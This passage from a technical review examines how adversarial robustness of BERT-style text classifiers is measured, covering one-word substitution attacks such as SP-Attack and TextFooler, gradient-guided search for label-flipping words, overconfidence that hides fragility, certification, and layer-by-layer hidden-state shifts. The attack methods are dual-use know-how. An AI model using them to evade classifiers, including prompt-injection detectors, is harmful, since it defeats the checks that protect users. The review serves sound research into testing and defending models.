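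This puts ρ between average-case and worst-case robustness. It averages over words, but for each word it takes the most damaging position. In a sentence with 32 positions, a pair counts as a failure even if the word flips the prediction at only one of them. If all sentences were that length, a ρ of 84% could mean that a random replacement flips as few as 0.5% of predictions, rather than 16%. Longer sentences also tend to lower ρ because they offer more positions.

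#### Estimating ρ without trying everything

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so trying each one at every position in 10,000 sentences of 30 words would take 9 billion runs of the classifier. Xu and colleagues left out punctuation and word fragments, which reduces the vocabulary to about 20,000 words and the total to 6 billion runs. They ran the full search for BERT on two datasets. It took 197 GPU-hours on news topics (720 seconds per sentence) and 115 on film reviews (415 seconds per sentence), which implies that it covered only about 1,000 sentences from each.

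Their faster method, the efficient upper bound algorithm, uses the classifier's gradients to decide which replacements to try:

1. Replace the word at position k with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word. Run the classifier on this masked sentence sₖ to get the log-probability of the correct label y, and compute its gradient with respect to the mask's embedding.
2. Estimate the log-probability after putting word w at that position: u = log f(y|sₖ) + gradient · (E(w) − E(mask)), where E is the embedding. This needs only a dot product for each word, not another run of the classifier.
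3. After doing this for all positions, sort the replacements by u and test them on the real classifier, starting with the lowest. Stop after m failures in a row.
4. Sort the words by how many other sentences of the same class they have already flipped. Test each at its most promising position, and again stop after m failures in a row.

The algorithm runs the classifier on each edited sentence, so every flip it records is real. But it may miss some flips, so it gives a lower bound for κ and an upper bound for ρ. With the default m of 512, it needed about 12,200 classifier runs per film-review sentence, roughly 2% of the runs in the full search. It estimated BERT's ρ at 91.5% on news topics, where the exact value was 90.9%, and at 86.4% on film reviews, where the exact value was 83.8%.

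An error of 2.6 points matters because, on the training sentences from film reviews, the estimates for BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT) and RoBERTa are all within 2 points of one another. If the algorithm misses more flips in one model than in another, it could rank them in the wrong order.

#### Results by model and dataset

Each cell below gives clean accuracy, estimated ρ on the test set, and the success rate of SP-Attack, all in per cent. SP-Attack, from Xu and colleagues, tries the 50 words with the highest κ and changes one word per sentence. A changed prediction counts as a success only if a sentence encoder rates the similarity between the original and altered sentences above 0.8.

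| Dataset | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG) | 93.7 / 90.1 / 82.7 | 94.0 / 91.6 / 89.9 | 93.9 / 92.8 / 78.7 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 87.7 / 77.2 / 93.5 | 85.9 / 72.7 / 73.2 | 89.6 / 79.0 / 85.9 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 80.6 / 76.6 / 82.1 | 78.7 / 74.3 / 85.1 | 81.4 / 78.8 / 68.1 |
| Hate speech | 94.5 / 71.4 / 92.1 | 93.3 / 72.9 / 94.2 | 94.3 / 72.7 / 86.1 |

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of ρ. BERT is slightly more accurate on hate speech than on news topics, but its ρ is almost 19 points lower. The two robustness scores can also disagree, because ρ averages over the whole vocabulary while the attack needs only one of 50 words to work. On the MR film reviews, DistilBERT has the lowest ρ and the lowest attack success rate of the three models, so it appears the least robust by the first score and the most robust by the second.

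A few words can flip far more texts than the rest. In the full search on BERT, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the news texts and 12.4% of the film reviews. For the top 0.1% of words, the figures were 38.7% and 49.4%. Even if each of these top words could flip every sentence, they would account for only about 1% of the successful sentence–word pairs, because nearly all the other words can flip some sentences too. The κ values therefore don't support the statement in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025, MIT News) that the top 0.1% could account for almost half of all the reversals. The "almost half" fits the share of film reviews that a single top word can flip.

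#### What ρ counts as a failure

Neither κ nor ρ checks whether a replacement keeps the meaning or the correct label. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" counts as a successful flip, even though the new prediction is right. How much this matters depends on the task. On news topics, seven of the ten words with the highest κ relate to technology, and "Linux" alone can flip 49% of the texts. Xu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of a superficial association, since one mention of Linux does not turn a sports report into a technology story. On film reviews, most of the top ten are negative words such as "never", which can reverse a verdict, so even a perfect sentiment classifier would have a ρ below 100%.

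Human checks have covered SP-Attack's edits but not ρ itself. Xu and colleagues took 100 texts per dataset on which SP-Attack and two older attacks had all succeeded, and asked two crowd workers about each. The workers judged that SP-Attack's version kept the original label 87% of the time for news topics and 93% for film reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. SP-Attack's edits had passed a similarity filter and been selected for fluency, while most of the replacements used to calculate ρ had not.

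A very high ρ may even be a warning sign. SP-Defense, a training method from the same paper, adds sentences with a replaced word to the training data and keeps their original labels. On film reviews, it raised BERT's ρ from 86.4% to 99.8% on the training sentences but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on the test set, so much of the gain is specific to those training sentences. Some of it could also be over-stability, which contrast sets would reveal. A safer version of ρ would count only replacements that raters, or at least a strict filter, had approved for that sentence.

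### When overconfidence looks like robustness

Most searches rely on the model's output probabilities, so they can fail even when the model isn't robust. If the probabilities hardly change when TextFooler deletes or replaces a word, TextFooler can't identify which words matter or which replacements bring the prediction closer to flipping.

Temperature scaling shows how this can happen. It divides every label's score by a positive constant T before the softmax. This doesn't change which label has the highest score, but a T below 1 raises that label's probability. In the earlier example, a margin of 2.0 gave a probability of 88%. Suppose that deleting a word halves the margin, which lowers the probability to 73%. With T = 0.05, the margins become 40 and 20, and both probabilities are so close to 1 that single precision rounds them to exactly 1, so the word seems to have no influence. A very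 large T has a similar effect because it makes the labels' probabilities nearly equal, with or without the word.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on a DeBERTa classifier for film-review sentences. They also tested DDi, a method of adversarial training (training on deliberately harmful changes) that comes from computer vision. The table gives accuracy in per cent without an attack and under four attacks, the last of which changes characters instead of words:

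| Model | No attack | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 31.4 | 20.1 |
| Standard, made overconfident with a small T | 89.0 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 37.7 | 65.6 |
| The same, with recalibration before the attack | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 31.4 | 21.6 |
| DDi | 87.9 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| DDi, with recalibration before the attack | 87.9 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 31.8 | 22.9 |

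The overconfident model in the second row makes the same predictions as the standard one on every text. Its accuracy under TextFooler is three times as high only because TextFooler's search fails more often. The same pattern appeared with BERT and RoBERTa. The size of the increase depends on the data. Overconfidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 32% to 85% on news topics, but only from 6% to 17% on tweets labelled by emotion.

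Raina and colleagues traced DDi's unintended overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to a fixed length at every training update. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's average confidence from 97.1% to nearly 100% and its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 47.2%. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 18.8%. An implementation detail can therefore make one model look far more robust than another that is equally fragile.

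To recalibrate, the tester chooses the temperature T that makes the correct labels in a validation set most probable, attacks the rescaled model, and then tries the resulting texts on the original model. Any text that changes the rescaled model's prediction also changes the original's. This worked well for overconfident models but not for underconfident ones, so for the latter Raina and colleagues searched directly for the T at which an attack lowered accuracy the most. This search reduced an underconfident model's accuracy under DeepWordBug from 32.2% to 22.0%, close to the standard model's 20.1%.

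Ordinary fine-tuned classifiers are also overconfident, but far less so. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) fitted temperatures of about 2.0 for DeBERTa-v3 and 1.8 for DistilBERT, both fine-tuned to detect prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a language model). This much overconfidence probably hinders an attack's search very little. In the table, recalibrating the overconfident model is equivalent to recalibrating the standard one, and TextFooler did no better against the recalibrated model than against the standard model without recalibration.

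Some gains survive recalibration. Raina and colleagues found that training at a high temperature (200) raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% when both models were recalibrated. Wang and Lin report a much bigger gain from training at a temperature of 10, with DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rising from 8.6% to 55.0% on film-review sentences from a different dataset. But high-temperature training pushes the scores of different labels further apart, so a model run at the usual temperature of 1 afterwards is likely to be overconfident. The main text of Wang and Lin's paper describes no recalibration before the attacks, so some of the gain may be illusory.

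None of this affects a test with a fixed list of edits. T changes no label, so the flip rate is the same at every temperature, as Pinneri and Louizos prove for two labels and a threshold of 0.5. The reported rate can still change if a paper averages it over groups of inputs split by confidence. Pinneri and Louizos average the flip rates of three groups, "confidently unsafe", "ambiguous" and "confidently safe", and give each group equal weight regardless of size. For one guard model, ShieldGemma 9B, temperature scaling cut this average from 29.8% to 1.1% without changing any prediction. It only moved inputs between groups, which changed the denominators of the groups' flip rates.

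### Failed attacks and guarantees

Recalibration removes one reason for a search to miss harmful edits, but others remain, so accuracy under attack can still be higher than worst-case accuracy, though never lower. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate, which is a proof that no edit within a defined set changes the prediction. It is never higher than worst-case accuracy, and it can be lower because an attempted proof may fail even when no harmful edit exists.

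The full search behind ρ provides the simplest certificate. If it finds no flip for a sentence, no one-word replacement from that vocabulary can change the prediction. For a 32-word film review, the search takes about 640,000 runs and seven minutes on one GPU. Replacing any two words gives about 200 billion combinations, which would take the same GPU roughly four years.

Random deletion can provide a guarantee with less computation. The classifier labels many copies of a text, each with a different random set of words deleted, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion, a replaced word appears in only 10% of the copies, so replacing one word can change at most 10% of the votes. With two labels, a one-word replacement therefore can't change the prediction if the winning label has more than 60% of the votes. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses this idea to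 certify predictions against a limited number of added, deleted and replaced words. On four of five datasets, it beat an older method based on random masking in both accuracy and the number of edited texts its certificates cover. The vote shares are estimated from a sample of copies, so these guarantees hold only with high probability. They apply to the voting system, not to the original classifier, which reads the whole text once.

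For the same model and the same set of edits, worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Suppose accuracy under attack is 60% for model A and 50% for model B, while certified accuracy is 35% for A and 40% for B. A's worst-case accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, and B's is between 40% and 50%, so either model could be more robust. We could conclude that A is more robust only if its certified accuracy were above 50%.

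Even then, a poorly chosen set of edits makes the ranking unreliable. A certificate against every one-word replacement requires the label to stay the same when "dreadful" replaces "superb", so a sentiment classifier that labels both versions of this review correctly can't be certified on it.

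## Measuring how far hidden states move, layer by layer

A flip rate counts label changes, but it doesn't show where in the network the effect of an edit grows or fades. To find out, the tester has to compare the hidden states of the original and edited texts at every layer:

1. Run both texts through the model with dropout off. Dropout sets random numbers to zero during training, and if it stays on, even the same text gives different hidden states each time. Two runs of the original should be a distance of zero apart, or very nearly.
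2. Match each token of the original with its counterpart in the edited text.
3. Save every token's hidden state after every layer, and the embeddings as layer 0. A twelve-layer BERT gives thirteen vectors per token.
4. At each layer, compute the distance between matched states separately for the edited token, for the other tokens (as an average) and for the classification token, which the head reads.
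5. Average each of the three distances over many texts, and report the spread as well.

When "terrific" replaces "superb", a non-zero distance at layer 0 for any other token points to a mistake in the matching.

A single distance for the whole text can mislead because it can grow even when the edited token moves no further. Suppose that at one layer the edited token has shifted by 1.0 and the other 99 tokens have not moved. At the next layer, the edited token's shift is still 1.0, but each of the others has shifted by 0.1. The Euclidean distance over all the tokens rises from 1.0 to 1.41.

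The last hidden state needs extra care in models that normalise before each sublayer, such as ModernBERT. Some libraries save it after an additional normalisation step, which puts it on a different scale from the states of earlier layers.

### When an edit changes the number of tokens

If the tokenizer splits the misspelling "suprb" into three fragments, the example review has fourteen tokens instead of twelve. The eleventh token is a fragment in the edited text but the full stop in the original, so comparing by position would measure the distance between the hidden states of two unrelated tokens. The tester has to match the tokens around the misspelling by their text. Even after matching, the full stop has moved from position 11 to position 13, and in BERT this alone changes its input vector.

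The misspelled word now has three hidden states, while the original has one. *TokDrift* (2025), which tests language models on program code with altered names and spacing, uses the hidden state of the last token in each changed stretch. This suits decoders, where only the last fragment's hidden state can depend on all the other fragments. In an encoder, every fragment's hidden state can depend on the whole text, so averaging them is just as reasonable, as long as the same rule applies to every model.

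The classification token always comes first, so it needs no matching, but its shift combines the effects of the misspelling and the extra tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) separates these effects with a control. In one of its examples, "young" is a single token, while the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". The control keeps the correct spelling but splits the word into two tokens. The shift from the whole word to the split word shows the effect of tokenization, and the shift from the split word to the typo shows the effect of the spelling. The control isn't perfect, because a tokenizer like BERT's wouldn't normally split a word in its vocabulary, so the split word is itself an unusual input.

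The same typo can also change the input more for one model than for another. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos such as "doctro", because one wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. If two models have different tokenizers, a larger hidden-state shift in one may come from its tokenized input rather than its layers. Typos can also cut text from long inputs. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so in a review at that limit, a typo that adds two tokens causes two others to be cut from the end.

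### Euclidean, relative and cosine distance

Let h be a token's hidden state in the original text and h′ its state in the edited text, both after the same layer. Three distances are common:

- Euclidean distance: ‖h′ − h‖
- Relative distance: ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖
- Cosine distance: 1 − h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

They can give different pictures of the same edit. In this invented example, the hidden states have only two numbers and double in length between the layers shown:

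| Layer | Original | Edited | Euclidean | Relative | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 6 | (20, 0) | (20, 2) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 12 | (40, 0) | (40, 4) | 4 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The Euclidean distance quadruples only because the network has made all its vectors longer, so the increase is not evidence of amplification. If the distance to the boundary between the labels has grown by the same factor, the prediction is no closer to flipping than before.

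Cosine distance ignores changes in a vector's length. A shift from (10, 0) to (15, 0) has a cosine distance of 0 but a relative distance of 0.5. The shift can still change the margin, because the head multiplies the full vector by its weights.

Relative and cosine distance can also mislead, because a large constant component in the hidden states makes both smaller. If every hidden state at a layer had a third number that was always 100, the shift at layer 2 would still be 1, but the relative distance would fall from 0.10 to 0.01 and the cosine distance from 0.005 to 0.00005. The constant component need not affect the head's output, so the edit would be just as likely to change the prediction.

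A better baseline is the average distance between unrelated texts at the same layer, which leaves out anything that all texts share. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of baseline for models that answer questions about images. In the smallest model tested, writing a misleading answer on the image left about four out of five answers unchanged, even though it moved the final hidden states almost as far as switching to an unrelated image.

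Comparing models with different numbers of dimensions requires one more correction. If every number in the hidden state changes by the same amount, the Euclidean distance is 15% larger with 1,024 numbers than with 768. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which uses hidden states to detect attacks, removes this effect before calculating how much each layer amplifies a change. It found that an attack's amplification can be concentrated in a few layers.

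### Small swaps in a fine-tuned BERT

Conti and colleagues ran three experiments with their nearest-token swaps on a BERT fine-tuned on IMDb reviews.

The first experiment tested whether the choice of norm, the way of measuring a vector's length, affects which swaps count as smallest. It compared Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences and the largest single difference. For each norm, it counted how often each token appeared among the five smallest swaps in each of 500 reviews. The counts for any two norms had a correlation of 0.99. For the 20 most frequent tokens, which made up 90% of the replacements, the rank correlations were between 0.92 and 0.96.

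Conti and colleagues link this agreement to the theorem that all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent. But the theorem doesn't guarantee similar rankings, because in 768 dimensions the ratio of Euclidean length to the largest single difference can be anywhere between 1 and about 28. The agreement is an empirical result about these swaps, most of which changed punctuation or numbers. It also concerns totals over 500 reviews, so the token that moves most in a given review could still depend on the norm.

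In the second experiment, they grouped words into ten bins by frequency and took up to 50 sentences per bin. Swapping a rarer word moved the embeddings further. They attribute this to common words being more likely to have close neighbours in the vocabulary. The same rule will therefore make larger edits to a dataset with many rare words, which matters when comparing datasets. The experiment measured only the embeddings, so it doesn't show whether these larger shifts persist in deeper layers.

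The third experiment followed the five smallest swaps through all twelve layers, measuring the shift in hidden states as a Euclidean distance over the whole sentence. The shift grew with depth, then dropped in the last layer. It varied more between sentences in deeper layers. The shifts from the two smallest swaps stayed below those from the other three, which were almost indistinguishable from one another.

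Conti and colleagues conclude that early layers are more robust to edits, but the rise has other possible explanations. They did not divide by the length of the hidden states, so the rise may only reflect longer vectors in later layers. And because they compared whole sentences, it may partly reflect the change spreading to more tokens.

The shift doesn't always grow from layer to layer either. *TokDrift* measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the changed tokens. The similarity started near 0, rose in the middle layers and fell at the last layer, so by this measure the shift shrank through the first half of the network. The edits, models and distance measure all differ from those in the BERT study, so the two results don't contradict each other.

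### Recovering the original word from a deeper layer

Conti and colleagues also looked up which token embeddings were closest in direction to a hidden state. For the word "ashamed" in one review, the closest embedding was "ashamed" itself up to layer 9. After layer 12, the closest were the separator token, "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". The word seems to have disappeared, but the network may still hold information about it in a form this test would miss.

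In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran 408 pairs of sentences through a pretrained BERT without fine-tuning. For each layer, they trained a linear map to turn a token's hidden state back into its input vector, then checked which input vector from the same text was closest to the result. They counted a token as identifiable if the closest vector was its own. With cosine distance, the method recovered 93% of tokens even after the last layer. Euclidean distance worked less well, which suggests that a token's identity lies mostly in the direction of its hidden state. Without a trained map, hidden states stayed close to their input vectors only up to layer 4, and the recovery rate then fell steadily.

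The 93% result is less impressive than it sounds, because the right token had to be picked from only about 53 in each text, rather than from the 30,000 in the vocabulary. The input vectors also include the token's position, which may help. Brunner and colleagues argue that position can't be the only clue, since earlier research found that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3.

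If most words can still be identified from the top layer's hidden states, the label can stay the same without the shift at the edited token fading. "Superb" and "terrific" can have different hidden states up to the top layer while the classification token's hidden state barely moves. However, the study didn't test whether the method can tell near-synonyms apart, and texts rarely contain both words of such a pair.

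Each hidden state also depends heavily on the rest of the text. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state. A token's median contribution to its own hidden state was 31% after the first layer and 11% after the last.

### Why the shift falls in the last layer

Conti and colleagues attribute the fall to fine-tuning, but they did not run the same edits through the pretrained model. Brunner and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning is at most part of the cause. The last layer of their BERT already behaved differently before fine-tuning, and a map trained on layer 11 worked much worse on layer 12. They suspect that the difference comes from one of BERT's pretraining tasks, deciding whether one passage follows another, because that task uses only the classification token.

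They also compared the pretrained model with versions fine-tuned on two tasks, detecting paraphrases and judging grammaticality. This time they matched each token's state after a layer with the states just before that layer. In the last layer, fine-tuning made the matches much less accurate under Euclidean distance but had little effect under cosine distance. So fine-tuning changes the last layer, which supports part of Conti and colleagues' explanation. But it seems to change the vectors' lengths more than their directions, so the fall in Euclidean distance may be partly due to shorter vectors.

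The fall in distance may also occur mostly in vectors that the classifier doesn't use. In one review that Conti and colleagues examined, the last hidden states of many different tokens were closest to the same vocabulary entry, "scenery". If fine-tuning makes the unused hidden states alike, they will differ less between the original and edited texts, and a whole-sentence distance will fall even if the classification token moves as far as it did before fine-tuning.

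Running the same 2,500 swaps through the pretrained and fine-tuned models would show whether fine-tuning is needed to explain why the shift falls in this BERT. If the shift falls in both models, it isn't. If the shift falls only in the fine-tuned model, and this still holds for the classification token after dividing by vector length, Conti and colleagues are probably right. A general claim would need more models, more tasks and several fine-tuning runs for each.

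### Dividing the output change by the distance

Instead of treating distance as the result, a study can ask how strongly the output reacts to a given distance. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, did this for CLIP, a type of model that represents texts and images in the same space and can rank images by how well they match a query. They edited 190 search queries and ranked about a million video frames before and after each edit. Instability is 1 minus the overlap between the two rankings, with more weight on the top places. Their brittleness index is

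B = log(instability × D / d),

where d is the cosine distance between the original and edited queries, and D is the average distance between different queries. Multiplying by D corrects for the scale of each model's embedding space.

The two measures gave opposite results. Paraphrases, synonyms and queries cut down to keywords changed the rankings most, but changes to punctuation and capital letters had the highest brittleness because they moved the query so little. The measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. One multilingual model had below-average instability but was much more brittle than the most robust models.

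Tran and Rossetto conclude that CLIP overreacts to trivial edits, which may be true, but their formula favours this result. For small angles, cosine distance is about half the square of the angle. If instability is proportional to the angle, halving the angle halves the instability but cuts the distance to a quarter, so the ratio of instability to distance doubles. A model that responds evenly to edits of every size would then look more brittle under small edits. Using the angle instead of the cosine distance would avoid this.

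For a linear classification head, the equivalent ratio is the change in the margin divided by the length of the shift δ:

|(w₁ − w₂)·δ| / ‖δ‖ = ‖w₁ − w₂‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the shift and the head direction. Since the head is fixed, this ratio varies between edits only because their shifts point in different directions.

### Predicting flips from the head's direction

With two labels, the shift against the head direction divided by the distance to the boundary predicts every flip if the tester calculates it from the edited text's final hidden state. This works only because it repeats the head's calculation. Kalita and Singh (2026) make the same point about a related bound in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, and say that such a check can only test the implementation. A real test has to predict flips from an earlier layer,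 from the original text alone or from other edits.

The closest test on a fine-tuned text classifier comes from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*. They used FinBERT, a BERT for financial sentiment with a linear head, and generated up to 40 paraphrases for each of 185 sentences that it classified correctly. A separate sentence encoder measured how far each paraphrase was from the original in meaning. Their score is

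Z = γ / √Σ,

where γ is the distance to the boundary and √Σ is the furthest that paraphrasing can move the hidden state along the head direction, per unit of change in meaning, according to a linear approximation. A low Z means that a small change in meaning should be enough to flip the label.

Z ranked the sentences well. Its AUC was 0.91 for predicting whether a sentence had a paraphrase that flipped the label within the median distance tested. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a flip gets a riskier score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The rank correlation between Z and the smallest change in meaning that flipped the label was 0.58. But every flip took a larger change than Z predicted, so Z is useful only for ranking sentences.

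The study also shows why raw distance could mislead. Paraphrasing typically moved FinBERT's hidden state about five times as far in the direction of greatest movement as it could along the head direction. In a second test, which blended token embeddings instead of paraphrasing, the factor was about eleven.

Even so, the result doesn't show that Z predicts flips better than raw distance does. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari didn't compare the two, or test the margin on its own. They also calculated Σ from the same paraphrases whose flips they then predicted, so the 0.91 is partly due to this reuse.

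Other evidence from 2026 comes from different kinds of models:

- Input distance was a poor guide to flips in Kalita and Singh's image classifiers. On one dataset, JPEG compression moved the images half as far as a change in brightness but flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8%.
- Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied the output layer of three language models to the hidden states of earlier layers. When rewording a maths problem turned a right answer wrong, the predictions for the two versions diverged about two layers earlier than in other cases. But the best measure for each model had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.68.
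- In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), two rewrites of a prompt could both move a language model's hidden states far while only one changed the answer. What predicted failures was how much room the answer had before it changed and how much of the shift reached the output. A correction to one attention component repaired 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random corrections of the same size repaired none.

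The repair experiment is the strongest evidence here that direction matters as well as distance, because it held the size of the correction constant.

A tester can also estimate which predictions are safe without running the edits on each new text. Kalita and Singh apply the edits to a set of unlabelled calibration inputs and record √2 times the largest shift in the label scores for each input. With 999 inputs and a 5% risk, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. A new input passes if its margin is above the threshold, and at most 5% of new inputs will pass and still change label under the edits. This limit held in all 84 of their runs. It applies only if the new inputs resemble the calibration set and the edits are of the same kind.

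None of these studies compares raw distance with the shift along the head direction on the same edits to a fine-tuned text classifier. A fair comparison could start from a middle layer, where the head's weights don't apply directly but the gradient of the margin can take their place. If gₜ is the gradient with respect to token t's hidden state and δₜ is that token's shift, the predicted loss of margin as a share of the original margin m is

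r = −(Σ gₜ·δₜ) / m.

The tester would calculate the AUC for predicting flips from r, the raw distance, the margin alone, and the raw distance divided by the margin. The last is the most important control because it uses the same margin as r but ignores direction. r therefore needs a higher AUC than this control to show that the direction of the shift helps predict flips.

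## How attention, residual connections and normalisation carry a change forward

Attention spreads the effect of an edit to other tokens, while the residual connection keeps it at the edited position. How much of the change reaches the classification token depends on the balance between the two, which normalisation shifts.

### What one changed vector does to an attention layer

An attention sublayer in BERT has twelve heads, which run the same calculation in parallel with different weights, so we follow just one. The head computes a query, a key and a value W x from each token's input vector x. The score of token i with token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant, which we can write as x_iᵀA x_j with a single matrix A. A softmax turns token i's scores into attention weights, and the head's output for token i is the average of all the tokens' values using those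 weights.

Suppose an edit changes token k's vector from x_k to x_k + Δ. Any other token i has the same query as before, so only one of its scores changes, the one with token k. It changes by c = x_iᵀAΔ. If token i's weight on token k was P, it is now

P′ = P·exp(c) / (1 − P + P·exp(c)).

Let v be token k's old value and m the weighted average of all the other values. The output at token i was Pv + (1 − P)m, and it becomes P′(v + WΔ) + (1 − P′)m. The difference is

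change at token i = P′·WΔ + (P′ − P)·(v − m).

The first term is the value path, which passes on the edited token's new content in proportion to the attention weight on that token. The second is the score path, which shifts token i's attention weight between the edited token and the other tokens. This shift has no effect if the edited token's value equals the average of the other tokens' values.

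The softmax makes the score path very uneven. In a text of 50 tokens with equal weights, each weight starts at 2%:

| Change in score, c | New weight on the edited token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 75% |

The edited token's query also changes, which can change all of that token's attention scores at once. For a small Δ, the query change adds about W·C·AᵀΔ to the token's output, where C is the covariance of the token vectors under token k's attention weights. A changed query therefore alters the output more when the attended tokens differ more. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) splits the effect of small changes into the same three parts: values, other tokens' scores and the token's own query.

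This describes the first layer after a one-for-one replacement. From the second layer on, every token's input has changed, so all three effects occur at every token.

### Why most scores might barely move

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, argued that c is usually tiny. They assume that the edit has length at most δ and that the token vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. Their theorem says that the average size of the score change is then at most

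E|c| ≤ C·δ/√d,

where C is the product of the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. The proof takes four steps:

1. Write c as x·u, where x is the other token's vector and u = AΔ is fixed. The length of u is at most Cδ.
2. The squares of x's coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special on a sphere, so each square averages 1/d.
3. Flipping the sign of one coordinate leaves the distribution unchanged, so the product of two different coordinates averages zero. Therefore E[c²] = ‖u‖²/d.
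4. An average absolute value is never larger than the root of the average square, so E|c| ≤ ‖u‖/√d ≤ Cδ/√d.

The published proof uses the average of a coordinate where it needs the average of its square. The theorem is correct, but this step fails because the average of a coordinate is zero by symmetry. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the average square also gives a tighter bound on how many scores change a lot. For Cδ = 1 and d = 768, Hsieh and colleagues' bound allows up to 36% of tokens to have a score change of 0.1 or more, while the Chebyshev bound allows only 13%.

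With 768 dimensions, the bound is 1/28 of the worst case. The reduction is by a factor of √d, the same factor that separates random from worst-case noise in a linear classifier, and it likewise depends on the vectors having no preferred direction.

Real token vectors do not satisfy the assumption. Castin and colleagues point out that layer normalisation places its outputs on an ellipsoid whose centre is generally not zero. They also report that the vectors entering an attention layer of BERT have an average length of about 15.5, not 1. Each attention score is computed by multiplying two such vectors, so if the edit grows in proportion, the bound grows by a factor of about 240 (15.5²).

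The theorem does not show that the score changes are negligible in pretrained BERT and GPT-2, although they may be much smaller than its bound. Castin and colleagues multiplied the squared length of the vectors by a quantity based on the eigenvalues of A, and got values between about 100 and 1,000 for these models. Dividing by 28 puts the bound at no less than about 4 to 36 for an edit as long as a token vector. In the table above, a score change of 3 was enough to raise a weight from 2% to 29%.

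Token vectors that aren't centred on the origin cause a separate problem. If they have mean μ and covariance Σ, then E[c²] = (μ·u)² + uᵀΣu. The first term doesn't shrink as d grows, and it moves all the tokens' scores in the same direction. Some models have a large mean. The DeBERTaV3 paper reports an average cosine similarity of 0.45 between token embeddings, which implies a mean vector of length about 0.67 after every vector is scaled to length 1. An edit whose u points along that mean would typically change scores by at least 0.67‖u‖, compared with 0.036‖u‖ in the theorem.

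The theorem also assumes that the edit is chosen before the other tokens are drawn, whereas an attacker sees the text first. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, looked for the most harmful change to one token of a given text. For an attention layer with random weights, they proved that the resulting relative change in the output doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, provided the number of tokens grows more slowly than the embedding dimension. In a fully connected random layer, the relative change shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tokens.

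The difference comes from the softmax. Bombari and Mondelli show that one token can be edited so that a fixed fraction of the tokens score it highly enough to move nearly all their attention to it. When they replaced the softmax with a simpler function, sensitivity appeared to fall as the text got longer. They also tested a pretrained BERT by changing one token of a 200-token text in the direction that the query–key matrix responds to most. This greatly changed the hidden states that the first layer produced, and the change grew in deeper layers.

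Bombari and Mondelli's worst-case result doesn't contradict Hsieh and colleagues' result, which concerns an average. The most harmful vector may not correspond to any word in the vocabulary, so the worst one-word edit may do less damage. Bombari and Mondelli regard sensitivity as an advantage, since a single word can reverse the meaning of a long text.

### The comparison with recurrent networks

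Hsieh and colleagues developed their theorem to explain an experiment comparing BERT with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and carries a running state forward. Their LSTM read in both directions and had an attention layer on top. On Yelp reviews, they also trained a three-layer BERT without pretraining. Test accuracy was 93.7% for BERT, 87.3% for the version without pretraining and 90.7% for the LSTM.

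The second task was MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT reached 83.5% and the LSTM 76%, and Hsieh and colleagues left out the unpretrained BERT because its accuracy was too low. They then attacked 100 examples that all the models had classified correctly, replacing one word in each. The attacks differ in how they choose the word to replace. Those marked "similar" also pick the replacement that moves the sentence's embedding least. The table gives success rates in per cent:

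| Word to replace | Yelp: LSTM | Yelp: BERT | Yelp: BERT, no pretraining | MultiNLI: LSTM | MultiNLI: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Each in turn, with synonyms from a list | 27 | 6 | 15 | 63 | 56 |
| Lowest attention | 16 | 11 | 32 | 57 | 53 |
| Lowest attention, similar | 16 | 10 | 32 | 55 | 52 |
| Highest attention | 62 | 17 | 35 | 78 | 54 |
| Highest attention, similar | 62 | 17 | 35 | 78 | 51 |
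| Most influential | 79 | 52 | 53 | 95 | 75 |
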